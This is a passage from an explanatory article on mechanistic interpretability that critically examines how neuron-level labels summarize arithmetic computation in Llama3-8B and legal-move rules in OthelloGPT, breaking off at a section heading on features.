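# Summarizing computation that is spread over hundreds of neurons and features

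## What a summary of a distributed mechanism claims

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a neural network take part in computing its outputs and what each part contributes. Much of the work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which take in text and score every word or piece of a word that could come next. When such a model completes "18 + 24 =" with "42", hundreds of parts usually each contribute a little to the answer. A full list of those parts and their activity would be accurate, but nobody could read it as an explanation, so researchers condense it by sorting the parts into labeled groups or by describing the joint activity of the whole population with a few variables. Any such summary leaves something out, and two teams can summarize the same network in ways that conflict.

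### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short numbers, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is one token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block computes something from the running vector, called the residual stream, and adds the result back to it. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that this additive design is useful because the final state is a sum that can be separated into the contributions of individual components.

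A neuron is one unit in an MLP block. Its activation is a single number that depends on the input, and that number scales one fixed vector. The output of the whole block is

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its vector. Only the activations change from prompt to prompt.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. Since a neuron's vector vᵢ is added to the residual stream, one can skip the remaining layers and multiply vᵢ by the unembedding matrix directly. This gives a number for each token, which can be read as the amount by which the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit when it is active.

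This shortcut is called the logit lens. nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 for the residual stream of GPT-2, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes its extension to the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. Models are not usually trained to make their intermediate states match the unembedding matrix, so the reading can be inaccurate. The tuned lens, described in *LLM Microscope* (2025), addresses this by first fitting a correction for each layer. A deeper limit is that the logit lens captures only a component's direct effect on the output. A neuron in layer 10 may matter mainly because it changes the activity of neurons in layer 20, and the logit lens cannot measure that, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

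Neurons are convenient units, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own direction, a particular mixture of neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. A feature is a direction or learned unit that responds to a recognizable kind of input. To look for features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that must rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as x has numbers, according to Zhang and colleagues. Training minimizes

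‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute feature activations)

where x̂ is the rewritten vector. The squared term penalizes errors in the copy. The other term pushes most features to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for that sparsity. A transcoder has a similar build but a different target. It receives what goes into an MLP layer and must produce what comes out, so that its features can stand in for the layer's neurons.

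The copies are imperfect, sometimes badly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4. The model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. A summary built on features therefore starts from an approximation of the network, even before anyone groups or labels the features.

### Changing a part to see what it does

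A neuron can be active on every addition problem without the answer depending on it. Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its activation. In an ablation, they set the activation to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and see which abilities the model loses. In activation patching, they replace it with the same component's activation on a different prompt. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". Components that shift the answer from Paris towards Rome carry the difference between the prompts. Patching misses components that carry what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

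One argument for patching is that it uses only values the component really takes, whereas setting the component to a constant such as zero may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) relay this argument in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In steering, researchers instead push an activation in a chosen direction, by scaling it up or down or adding a vector to it, and check how the output changes.

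Ablation also yields a score for a whole explanation. Suppose that an explanation names a set of components, which researchers call a circuit. They leave the circuit working, ablate everything else, and measure performance with some score m, such as the gap between the logit of the right answer and that of a wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(whole model) − m(everything ablated))

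If the gap is 5 in the whole model, 4 with only the circuit working and 1 with everything ablated, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. Subtracting 1 removes credit for whatever the model would score with no working parts, perhaps because it favors certain numbers on any prompt. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the whole model. Values above 1 are possible when the ablated parts were lowering the score. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use the term for two aims. Some want to find the parts that help performance, so higher is better. Others want to find every part with a strong effect, including harmful ones, so the ideal is exactly 1.

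### One algorithm or many partial rules

Some networks have a very short summary. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 marks. The network converts each operand (each of the two numbers, a and b) into angles on circles with five different frequencies, and combines the angles. It then gives each candidate answer c approximately the logit

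Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Each cosine reaches its maximum at the correct c, where the angle is zero. At other values of c, the five cosines are out of phase and partly cancel. The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple expression in a single frequency. Replacing the activations of all 433 with the values of those expressions raised the network's loss (its measure of error) by only 3% and did not change its accuracy.

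Hundreds of neurons also share the work in this toy network, but it is easy to summarize because a frequency and a few coefficients are enough to approximate most neurons' activity on all 12,769 pairs of operands, and one equation describes what the groups do together. Nanda and colleagues cautioned that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort, and that larger models use larger and more numerous circuits. Even on the toy task, different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms, according to earlier work cited in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

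A mechanism can also consist of many partial rules, none of which computes the answer on its own. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that Llama3-8B and other general-purpose language models do arithmetic this way, using what they call a "bag of heuristics". Each rule responds to a simple pattern and raises the logits of the answers that fit it. The rules have no order or common formula, so knowing one does not help anyone derive another.

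### Adding up votes for 18 + 24

A made-up example with three rules shows how a distributed mechanism can work. One rule responds when the sum is in the 40s, another when it is even, and the third when it leaves remainder 2 on division by 5. Each rule that responds adds one vote to every candidate answer that fits it. All three respond to 18 + 24.

| Rule | 42 | 44 | 47 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
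| In the 40s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder 2 when divided by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each rule also supports wrong answers, but 42 is the only number that fits all three. Ablating the "even" rule leaves 42 and 47 tied at two votes each, so an experimenter would conclude that the rule is necessary.

Now add a fourth rule, which responds when the sum ends in 2.

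| Rules at work | 42 | 44 | 47 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Original three without "even" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All four | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All four without "even" | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The same ablation no longer changes the winner. The "even" rule adds the same votes as before, but the new rule makes up for their loss, since a number ends in 2 exactly when it is even and leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. An ablation that leaves the answer unchanged is therefore weak evidence that a group does nothing. Nikankin and colleagues give overlap between rules as one reason why a real model loses only part of its accuracy when a whole type of arithmetic neuron is removed.

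The votes also show how much a faithfulness figure depends on the score used to calculate it. If we keep only the rules "in the 40s" and "ends in 2", 42 still wins, with two votes instead of four. If the score m is the number of votes for 42, faithfulness is 2/4, or 0.5. Nikankin and colleagues use a different m, the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any answer. On that measure, faithfulness would be 1, because 42 is still the top answer and the two rules therefore score the same as all four.

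### Groups, labels and a claim about how they combine

A summary of a distributed mechanism consists of groups of parts, a label for each group, and a claim about how the groups together produce the output. In the toy network, the groups are sets of neurons with a common frequency, the labels are the frequencies, and the claim is that the output is a sum of cosines. In the voting example, the groups are the neurons behind each rule, the labels are the rules, and the claim is that the votes add up. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into similar steps (decompose it, describe the components, validate the descriptions) and complain that researchers have often treated descriptions as conclusions before validating them.

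The grouping already depends on the choice of coordinates. Nanda and colleagues found a tidy structure in networks that add modulo a prime number. Networks that multiply instead seemed at first to lack this structure, because their activity involved every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent lack of structure to the analysis. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. When the analysis uses frequencies in the exponent instead of in the number itself, the neurons fall into clean groups.

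Given a grouping, a summary can do three things, and it can do one without the others. It can describe the computation in a way that a person can understand and repeat. It can predict the network's internal activity and its answers on new inputs. For 17 + 31, for example, the rule-based summary predicts that "in the 40s" and "even" respond and the others don't, which leaves 40, 42, 44, 46 and 48 tied. A good summary also predicts the network's mistakes. Finally, a summary can predict the effects of interventions that remove a group or change its activity.

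A summary that predicts answers well on ordinary inputs may still mispredict the effect of an intervention. The three-rule and four-rule mechanisms favor the same answers, with the same ties, on every possible sum, because the fourth rule adds support only to numbers that two other rules already support. No set of addition problems scored by the answers alone could tell the mechanisms apart, but ablating "even" does.

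Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured these gaps in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They tested short English descriptions, such as "days of the week", that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from those whose descriptions had scored best on an earlier automated check. The descriptions were easy to read but mediocre as predictions. Neurons were active on 64% of the test phrases that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fit the descriptions. The earlier check had missed this because it used just ten passages per neuron. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description reads "year 2000 and 2001", ten passages will rarely include a "2001" that would reveal the error.

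Larger groups of neurons did better on this test, even when the neurons were chosen at random. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize each described concept from the activations of 16 neurons. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and misses, was 0.73 out of 1 with neurons chosen for matching descriptions and 0.69 with randomly chosen neurons. A group of that size can therefore predict a concept fairly well without being meaningful.

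For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues used tasks that depend on a concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced neurons' activations with their values from another prompt, such as one about the year 2000 (an interchange intervention). If the neurons carry the year, the answer should become 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept changed it much more often, but many were needed. In the first layer, the best-matching 20%, which is hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

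## Sorting arithmetic neurons by the operands they respond to

Two operands and an operator define an arithmetic problem completely, so researchers can run a model on every pair of operands in some range and record when each neuron responds. This makes arithmetic neurons easier to describe accurately than neurons for a topic such as "days of the week", because nobody can list every text that mentions a day. Nikankin and colleagues built a method for sorting neurons by the operands they respond to. Their running example is "226 − 68 =", which Llama3-8B completes correctly with 158.

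### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic at all. On a problem such as 226 − 68, they patched one component at a time with its activation from a random other problem, such as 21 + 17. Call the original answer r (158) and the other answer r′ (38), and let P and P* be the model's probabilities before and after the replacement. The effect of the component is

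E = ½ · [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

If the replacement doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158, both terms are 1 and so E is 1.

Most of the MLP layers mattered, but only a few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention block) did. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Together with the MLP layers, these heads reached an average faithfulness of 0.96. Separate heads copy the first operand, the second operand and the operator to the position of the "=" sign, and the MLP layers in the second half of the network then process this information. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the "=" sign could predict the answer with high accuracy only from layer 16 onward.

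The team then measured E for individual neurons in those later layers and kept the 200 with the largest average effect in each of 16 layers. These 3,200 neurons are about 1.5% of the total in these layers, and faithfulness stayed high when the team replaced the activations of all the others with averages. The team made a separate list for each operator because, on average, the lists for two operators shared only 54% of their combined neurons.

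### A map of each neuron

For each neuron on a list, Nikankin and colleagues drew a heat map of its activation at the "=" sign. Each pixel's position shows the two operands, which range from 0 to 300, and its color shows the activation. An addition map has 90,601 pixels. Many maps have an obvious shape. A neuron that responds when the first operand lies in some range produces a band parallel to one axis, and one that responds to a range of sums produces a diagonal band.

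Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active on subtraction problems with a result between 150 and 180. Under the logit lens, its vector raises the logits of the same numbers. On 226 − 68, it adds a little to the logits of 158 and nearby numbers. Neurons for other patterns, such as even results, then raise the logit of 158 above the rest, as in the voting example.

Nikankin and colleagues call this kind of neuron a direct heuristic because it responds to a property of both operands together and raises the logits of the answers that match. An indirect heuristic responds to a single operand, and the vector it writes often has no visible connection to the answer. For example, neuron 10226 in layer 16 is labeled as responding to small operands, but the numbers whose logits it raises most include 922, 169, 322 and 258. Presumably later layers use what it writes, and the logit lens cannot measure that indirect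 effect.

From the maps, the team drew up five types of heuristic.

| Type | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies between two values | Differences from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Differences divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Sums with a 6 in the tens place |
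| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | A subtraction neuron that raises 0 |
| Multi-result (division only) | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Each type has many versions. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, ranges are 10, 30, 50 or 100 wide and start at regular intervals. Some of these intervals are coarse, so a neuron that responds when the second operand is between 105 and 205 gets the label "100 to 200". The modulo type covers division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15, which gives 83 possible remainders for each operand and another 83 for the result.

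### Matching neurons to labels

To decide whether a neuron fits a particular heuristic, the algorithm goes through the following steps.

1. Record the neuron's activation on every pair of operands.
2. For a direct heuristic, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's vector gives to the correct answer. For 226 − 68, this is the activation times the logit of 158. For an indirect heuristic, use the activation alone.
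3. List all problems that fit the heuristic, and call their number k.
4. List the k problems with the highest values from step 2.
5. Count the problems that appear on both lists and divide by k. If the score is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

Nobody knows the true labels, so Nikankin and colleagues set the threshold by manually estimating how many false and missed matches different values produced. At a threshold of 0.6, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator received at least one label. The team could not identify a pattern in the maps of the remaining neurons.

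Since both lists have the same length, a score of 0.6 means that 60% of the neuron's top problems fit the label and that these make up 60% of all the problems that fit it. A neuron can thus be given a label even when 40% of the problems it should respond to are not among its top problems.

The score also has no correction for chance. If a neuron's values are unrelated to a label, its expected score is the share of all problems that fit the label. For "even sum", that is 45,301 of the 90,601 pairs, or 50%. The table gives this chance level for several addition labels, and the fraction of the gap between chance and a perfect score that a neuron must cover to reach 0.6.

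| Label | Score expected by chance | Distance to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Even sum | 0.50 | 20% |
| First operand from 0 to 100 | 0.34 | 40% |
| Sum divisible by 3 | 0.33 | 40% |
| Sum divisible by 8 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Sum from 150 to 180 | 0.06 | 58% |

A neuron with random values would still fail the test for "even sum", because with so many pairs it would almost always score within half a percentage point of 50%. But a slight tendency toward even sums is enough to pass. If a neuron's values for odd and for even sums both follow a bell curve, the averages need to be only about half a standard deviation apart. Such a neuron would get the label "even sum" although 40% of its top problems had odd sums.

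A neuron with a narrower pattern can also pass. Suppose a neuron responds only to sums divisible by 4, and its values on all other sums are unrelated to whether they are even. Multiples of 4 are a quarter of all sums, so they fill half of the neuron's top list for "even sum". The other half comes from the remaining sums, a third of which are even. The score is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.67, even though the neuron stays inactive for half of all even sums. By the same calculation, any pattern that covers at least a third of the even sums passes.

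*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines how well 18 scores for neuron descriptions detect this kind of error. The tests made correct labels too narrow or too broad and checked whether the score fell. Only five scores, including F1, passed both tests. F1 equals the overlap that Nikankin and colleagues compute when the two lists have the same length, but their algorithm sets the length of the neuron's list according to the label, so labels that are too broad can still score well. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to the three pets in a set of six animal pictures. The label "animal" gets an F1 of 0.67, because it also covers the three pictures that leave the neuron inactive. In the matching algorithm, k would be six, so both lists would contain every picture and "animal" would get a perfect score.

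For direct heuristics, the multiplication in step 2 gives neurons another way to pass the test. If a neuron's vector raises the logits of even numbers, the product can be highest for even sums even when the neuron's activation has no connection with even sums. The earlier selection screens out neurons with the same activation on every problem, since replacing their activation changes nothing, but not neurons whose activation depends on something else, such as the size of an operand.

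These problems mostly affect broad labels. For a narrow label such as sums from 150 to 180, an unrelated neuron would score about 0.06, so a score of 0.6 is good evidence that the label fits. But the 91% figure counts both broad and narrow labels, so it may overstate how many neurons follow a clear rule.

### Removing neurons by label

If the labels are right, removing the neurons with a certain label should mainly reduce accuracy on the problems that fit it. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues set all its neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from a starting average of 95%, and it fell less on the others. They attribute the remaining accuracy to overlap between heuristics and to low recall, meaning that neurons with a label often fail to respond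 to some of the problems it covers.

Another experiment removed neurons chosen separately for each problem. For 226 − 68, for example, the researchers would identify the heuristics that apply, such as an even first operand or a result from 150 to 180, and remove the neurons with the highest matching scores for those heuristics. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. Removing the neurons with applicable heuristics reduced accuracy much more than the control did in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

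This is a good test of the labels as predictions, because the choice of neurons for each problem depends only on its operands and correct answer. It is a weaker test of the rules themselves, because for direct heuristics the matching score already counts how much a neuron adds to the logits of correct answers. The selected neurons were therefore likely to support 158 more than the control neurons did, even if they didn't follow the rules in their labels very closely.

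The labels did not predict the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that a shortage of them caused the errors. The two sets differed in how much the neurons added in total to the logit of the correct answer, which was slightly less for the problems the model got wrong. Calculating this total requires each neuron's activation on the problem and its weight for the answer, which a list of labels does not include.

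### How the heuristics develop in training

A bag of heuristics might have replaced some earlier mechanism during training. Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. They compared the final version, from step 143,000, with earlier versions taken every 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the earliest at which the model did reasonably well at arithmetic.

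The neurons that had a label at the end acquired it gradually. Other neurons also had labels at earlier stages, but the neurons that kept theirs until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. At every stage, removing the 25 best-matching neurons per layer for a given problem reduced accuracy to close to zero. If the model had relied mostly on a different mechanism, its accuracy should have fallen less.

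Pythia-6.9B is poor at arithmetic, however. Even the final version solves only 30% of addition problems, 27% of multiplication problems and 4% of subtraction problems. It solves 75% of division problems, but half of those problems have the answer 0. The removal experiment used only problems that the model could solve, so its results cover a small part of arithmetic. It also would not have detected a mechanism that disappeared before step 23,000.

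### Several labels per neuron, and other ways to group

A neuron can have several labels, and often they describe the same thing. The ten numbers that neuron 9208 in layer 31 raises most on addition problems are 250 to 259. It has three labels, for sums from 240 to 270, sums from 250 to 300 and sums with a 5 in the tens place. "Sums in the 250s" would be simpler and more accurate, but it is not one of the neuron's labels. A multiplication neuron in layer 30 has labels for a first operand, a second operand and a result divisible by 13. Since 13 is prime, a product is divisible by 13 only if one of its factors is, so the three labels amount to one rule. Groups of neurons sorted by such labels overlap heavily, so removing one group also removes parts of others.

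Nikankin and colleagues also chose their categories by looking at the neurons they wanted to classify. For example, they left out division by 12, 14 and anything from 16 upward because no neuron had matched (division by 10 and 100 falls under digit patterns). A high share of matches is less impressive when the labels come from the same neurons. They acknowledge that people may impose their own abstractions on a model, and suggest that the unclassified neurons could follow heuristics that nobody has recognized yet. That may be true, but then no unclassified neuron could count against the theory. Clustering methods offer an independent check because they need no list of labels.

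A much shorter list of labels covered a far smaller share of neurons. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, selected the 320 neurons in Llama3-8B with the largest effect on addition. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy from 92% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons changed nothing. The team then applied the 0.6 rule with only 30 labels, one for each digit in the ones, tens and hundreds place of the result. Only 66 neurons, about 20%, got a label. The comparison with 91% is not quite fair, because the team used fewer neurons and describes matching by activation alone, without multiplying by logits. Still, it suggests that the share of classified neurons depends heavily on which labels are available.

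The unlabeled neurons were still useful for telling digits apart. Du and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of all 320 neurons, and it identified the digits of the result with over 90% accuracy. They used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To turn a final 6 into a 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average activation on problems whose answer ends in 7. These changes succeeded 81% of the time in the ones place and 68% in the tens place. They failed most often when the two digits were 4 or 5 apart. The team tentatively links this to the helical representation of numbers that underlies the account of addition as rotation.

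In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) sorted the same model's neurons by digit position. They looked for neurons whose activation distinguishes the small sums within one column, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3. To test the groups, they ran 347 + 231 (578) and replaced the activations in the "ones" group with those from 261 + 512 (773). The model answered 573, which has the first two digits of 578 and the last digit of 773. For addition in Llama3-8B, only the intended digit changed in 51% of cases for the ones place, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

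Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the model adds in a structured way, column by column, rather than relying only on heuristics. The two descriptions are partly compatible. A neuron for results ending in 8 fits into the "ones" group, but a neuron for results from 150 to 180 concerns the hundreds and tens digits at once. The digit groups are also much larger, containing on average 60% of the neurons in a layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed for high faithfulness. The main experiments on digit groups exclude every problem that involves carrying or borrowing, such as 226 − 68.

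### The same sum in symbols, words and code

All the labels so far come from problems written in symbols, but a model's accuracy can depend heavily on the format. Llama3-8B solves 97% of multiplication problems with results below 1,000 when they are written as Python code, 75% when they are in symbols and 65% when they are word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) investigates whether Llama3-8B and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, use different neurons for each format or use the same ones differently.

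For each format and operator, the team collected 200 problems that the model answered correctly, half for finding neurons and half for testing them. Patching every neuron would have taken too long, so they first used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a replacement from gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in an activation). They then patched the 2,000 most promising neurons in each layer individually and kept the top 200. They call the neurons kept in all three formats the shared circuit.

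In Llama3-8B, the shared circuit has 733 to 803 neurons, depending on the operator, or about a quarter of the 3,200 neurons on each list. Three random lists of this size would share fewer than one neuron on average. The formats shared the largest proportion of neurons when the lists included only the top 50 to 100 per layer, so the most important neurons are also the most widely shared.

Naganna and colleagues then replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onward with averages. When they kept roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer, faithfulness for addition and subtraction came close to that of the full model. Faithfulness for multiplication and division rose more gradually as they kept more neurons. Removing only the shared neurons caused a steep loss, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. They left the attention heads and earlier layers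 intact, so these results concern only the last stage of the computation. The model could still extract the operation from a word problem differently than it does from other formats.

The same limit applies to the most striking experiment, which used operands that the model handled correctly in one format but not in another. The team copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. When these neurons came from lists of about 50 per layer, this repaired over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. In division, copying activations from word problems repaired about 90% of failures, but results with code were less stable and got worse as the lists grew. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost no failures.

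Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The repairs show that the same neurons can deliver the answer in either format, but they don't locate the original fault. The activations of late-layer neurons that support the right answer already carry much of that answer, so copying them could repair a run even if an earlier part of the network had misread the problem.

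To compare what the shared neurons do in each format, the team ran the matching algorithm separately on symbols, words and code, then sorted the labels into families such as "result range" or "operand modulo". The table shows how often a labeled neuron in Llama3-8B had the same set of families in all three formats. It also shows the average overlap between the sets for two formats, measured as the number of families in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. The chance levels come from shuffling the labels among the neurons.

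| Operation | Shared neurons | With a label | Identical sets (by chance) | Overlap of two sets (by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% (5.2%) | 0.700 (0.315) |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% (0.9%) | 0.707 (0.405) |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% (2.4%) | 0.757 (0.568) |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% (2.1%) | 0.488 (0.183) |

Elsewhere in the paper, Naganna and colleagues give higher figures for the overlap of two sets, such as 0.83 for addition. Either way, the agreement is well above chance. Multiplication has the highest overlap in the table, but also by far the highest chance level, because so many multiplication neurons belong to the same common families. Of the 784 shared addition neurons, 190 had no label, so their role in any format is unknown.

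Families are also a loose measure of a neuron's role. A neuron that responded to sums from 150 to 180 in symbols and to sums from 400 to 430 in code would count as consistent, because both labels belong to "result range". Part of the agreement between formats also follows from the algorithm. For labels about the result, the score multiplies a neuron's activation by the logits from its vector, and that vector is the same in every format. A neuron whose vector raises even numbers is therefore more likely to be labelled "even result" in every format, whatever makes it active. Shuffling labels between neurons does not correct for this. A stricter test would compare the heat maps across formats before multiplying by the logits.

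## Writing if-then rules for neurons in a network that plays Othello

An arithmetic problem has only two operands, so a neuron's responses fit on a two-dimensional map. An Othello board has 64 squares, each of which can be empty or hold a black or white disc, so no map can show how a neuron responds to every arrangement. Researchers have instead used if-then rules to describe neurons in networks trained on this game.

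Othello starts with four discs in the center. On each turn, a player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie between the new disc and another of the player's own along a row, column or diagonal. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's color. The legal moves depend on the current board, which depends on all earlier flips.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on transcripts of Othello games without being given the rules or the board. It has eight layers (numbered 0 to 7) and about 25 million parameters. Given a list of moves such as C3, C4, D5, it predicts the next one. Most later work examines a version trained on random legal moves, so the best it can do is give every legal move the same probability. More than 99% of its predictions are legal.

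The network receives only the moves, but a short program can replay them to work out what is on each square at every step. Researchers can therefore compare a neuron's activation with the true state of the game.

### Rules found by hand

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 investigation that found many such rules by hand. The earlier work tentatively concluded that OthelloGPT works as a bag of heuristics, but did not rule out that the network also contains a single short algorithm.

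Some of the rules update the network's internal record of the board. Neuron 421 in layer 1 responds when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning the opponent's. This is often correct, because a move at A4 can flip the discs next to it. But the rule doesn't depend on the colors of B4 and C4. If B4 already belonged to the opponent and A4 was legal because of a diagonal, nothing in the row flips, and the rule can mark C4 wrongly. Later layers usually correct such errors.

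Other rules detect legal moves. The 2024 investigation counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. It found 610 neurons whose activity matched a group of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 positions. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns.

Removing the neurons one at a time had little effect. In layers 3 to 6, ablating a neuron lowered the probability of the move it detects by an average of 1.5% and changed the probabilities of other squares by 0.03%. In layer 7, ablation raised the probability of the move by 15%, so these neurons suppress moves that earlier layers have promoted. They may help even out the probabilities of the legal moves.

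### Fitting a decision tree to each neuron

Singh and colleagues automated the search with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the game. There are five possible questions for each of the 64 squares, or 320 in total. They cover whether the square is "mine" (held by the player whose turn it is), whether it is "theirs" (held by the opponent), whether it is empty, whether the last move was there, and whether that move flipped the square's disc.

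The fitting algorithm starts with positions from 6,000 games and picks the question that best separates high activations from low ones. It then splits each of the two groups with another question and stops after at most four levels. This leaves up to 16 groups, and the tree predicts the average activation in a position's group.

To turn the tree into a rule, the team sorted the final groups into "on" and "off". They joined the answers along each route to an "on" group with "and", then joined the routes with "or". One route might give the condition "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" (the team numbers the rows from 0). These squares lie on a diagonal, and a disc at C0 would enclose the one at D1, so the condition describes one way C0 can become a legal move.

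The team scored each tree by the share of the variation in activation that it explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

Here a is the activation in a position, â is the tree's prediction and ā is the neuron's average. In layer 5, 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%) had an R² above 0.7, meaning the tree explains more than 70% of the variation in each neuron's activation. Layers 5 and 6, where the network computes which moves are legal, had the most neurons above this threshold.

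A linear formula that gives each question a weight did worse than the trees. This makes sense for a rule such as the one about C0, because a disc at E2 matters only if the other two conditions also hold. But four questions are too few for some lines, because the rule has to check five squares if a move would enclose three discs.

### Replacing and removing the neurons

Singh and colleagues also replaced the activations of well-described neurons with the predictions of their trees, across several layers at once, leaving out layer 7, which simple rules do not explain well. The network's move predictions stayed accurate. When the team instead set the same neurons to zero or to their averages, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees thus preserve much of what these neurons contribute, although the neurons without a good tree kept working normally.

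Another experiment tested individual rules. For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, the team chose two patterns that make the move legal, one on a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They randomly picked one pattern as the target and used the other as a control, then set to zero all neurons whose rules matched the target. If the rules are right, the move's probability should fall more in positions where only the target pattern makes it legal than where only the control does.

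The effect was clearest for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area:

| Effect on the legal move | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases below 10% of original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases below 5% of original probability | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Cases below 1% of original probability | 7.7% | 0.8% |

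Singh and colleagues describe the damage as about 5 to 10 times stronger for the target pattern. That is true of the last two rows, but the average fall in probability was only twice as large. In about two thirds of the target cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. The neurons clearly contribute to the moves their rules describe, but other parts of the network must also support those moves, as the team acknowledges.

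### Rules for features instead of neurons

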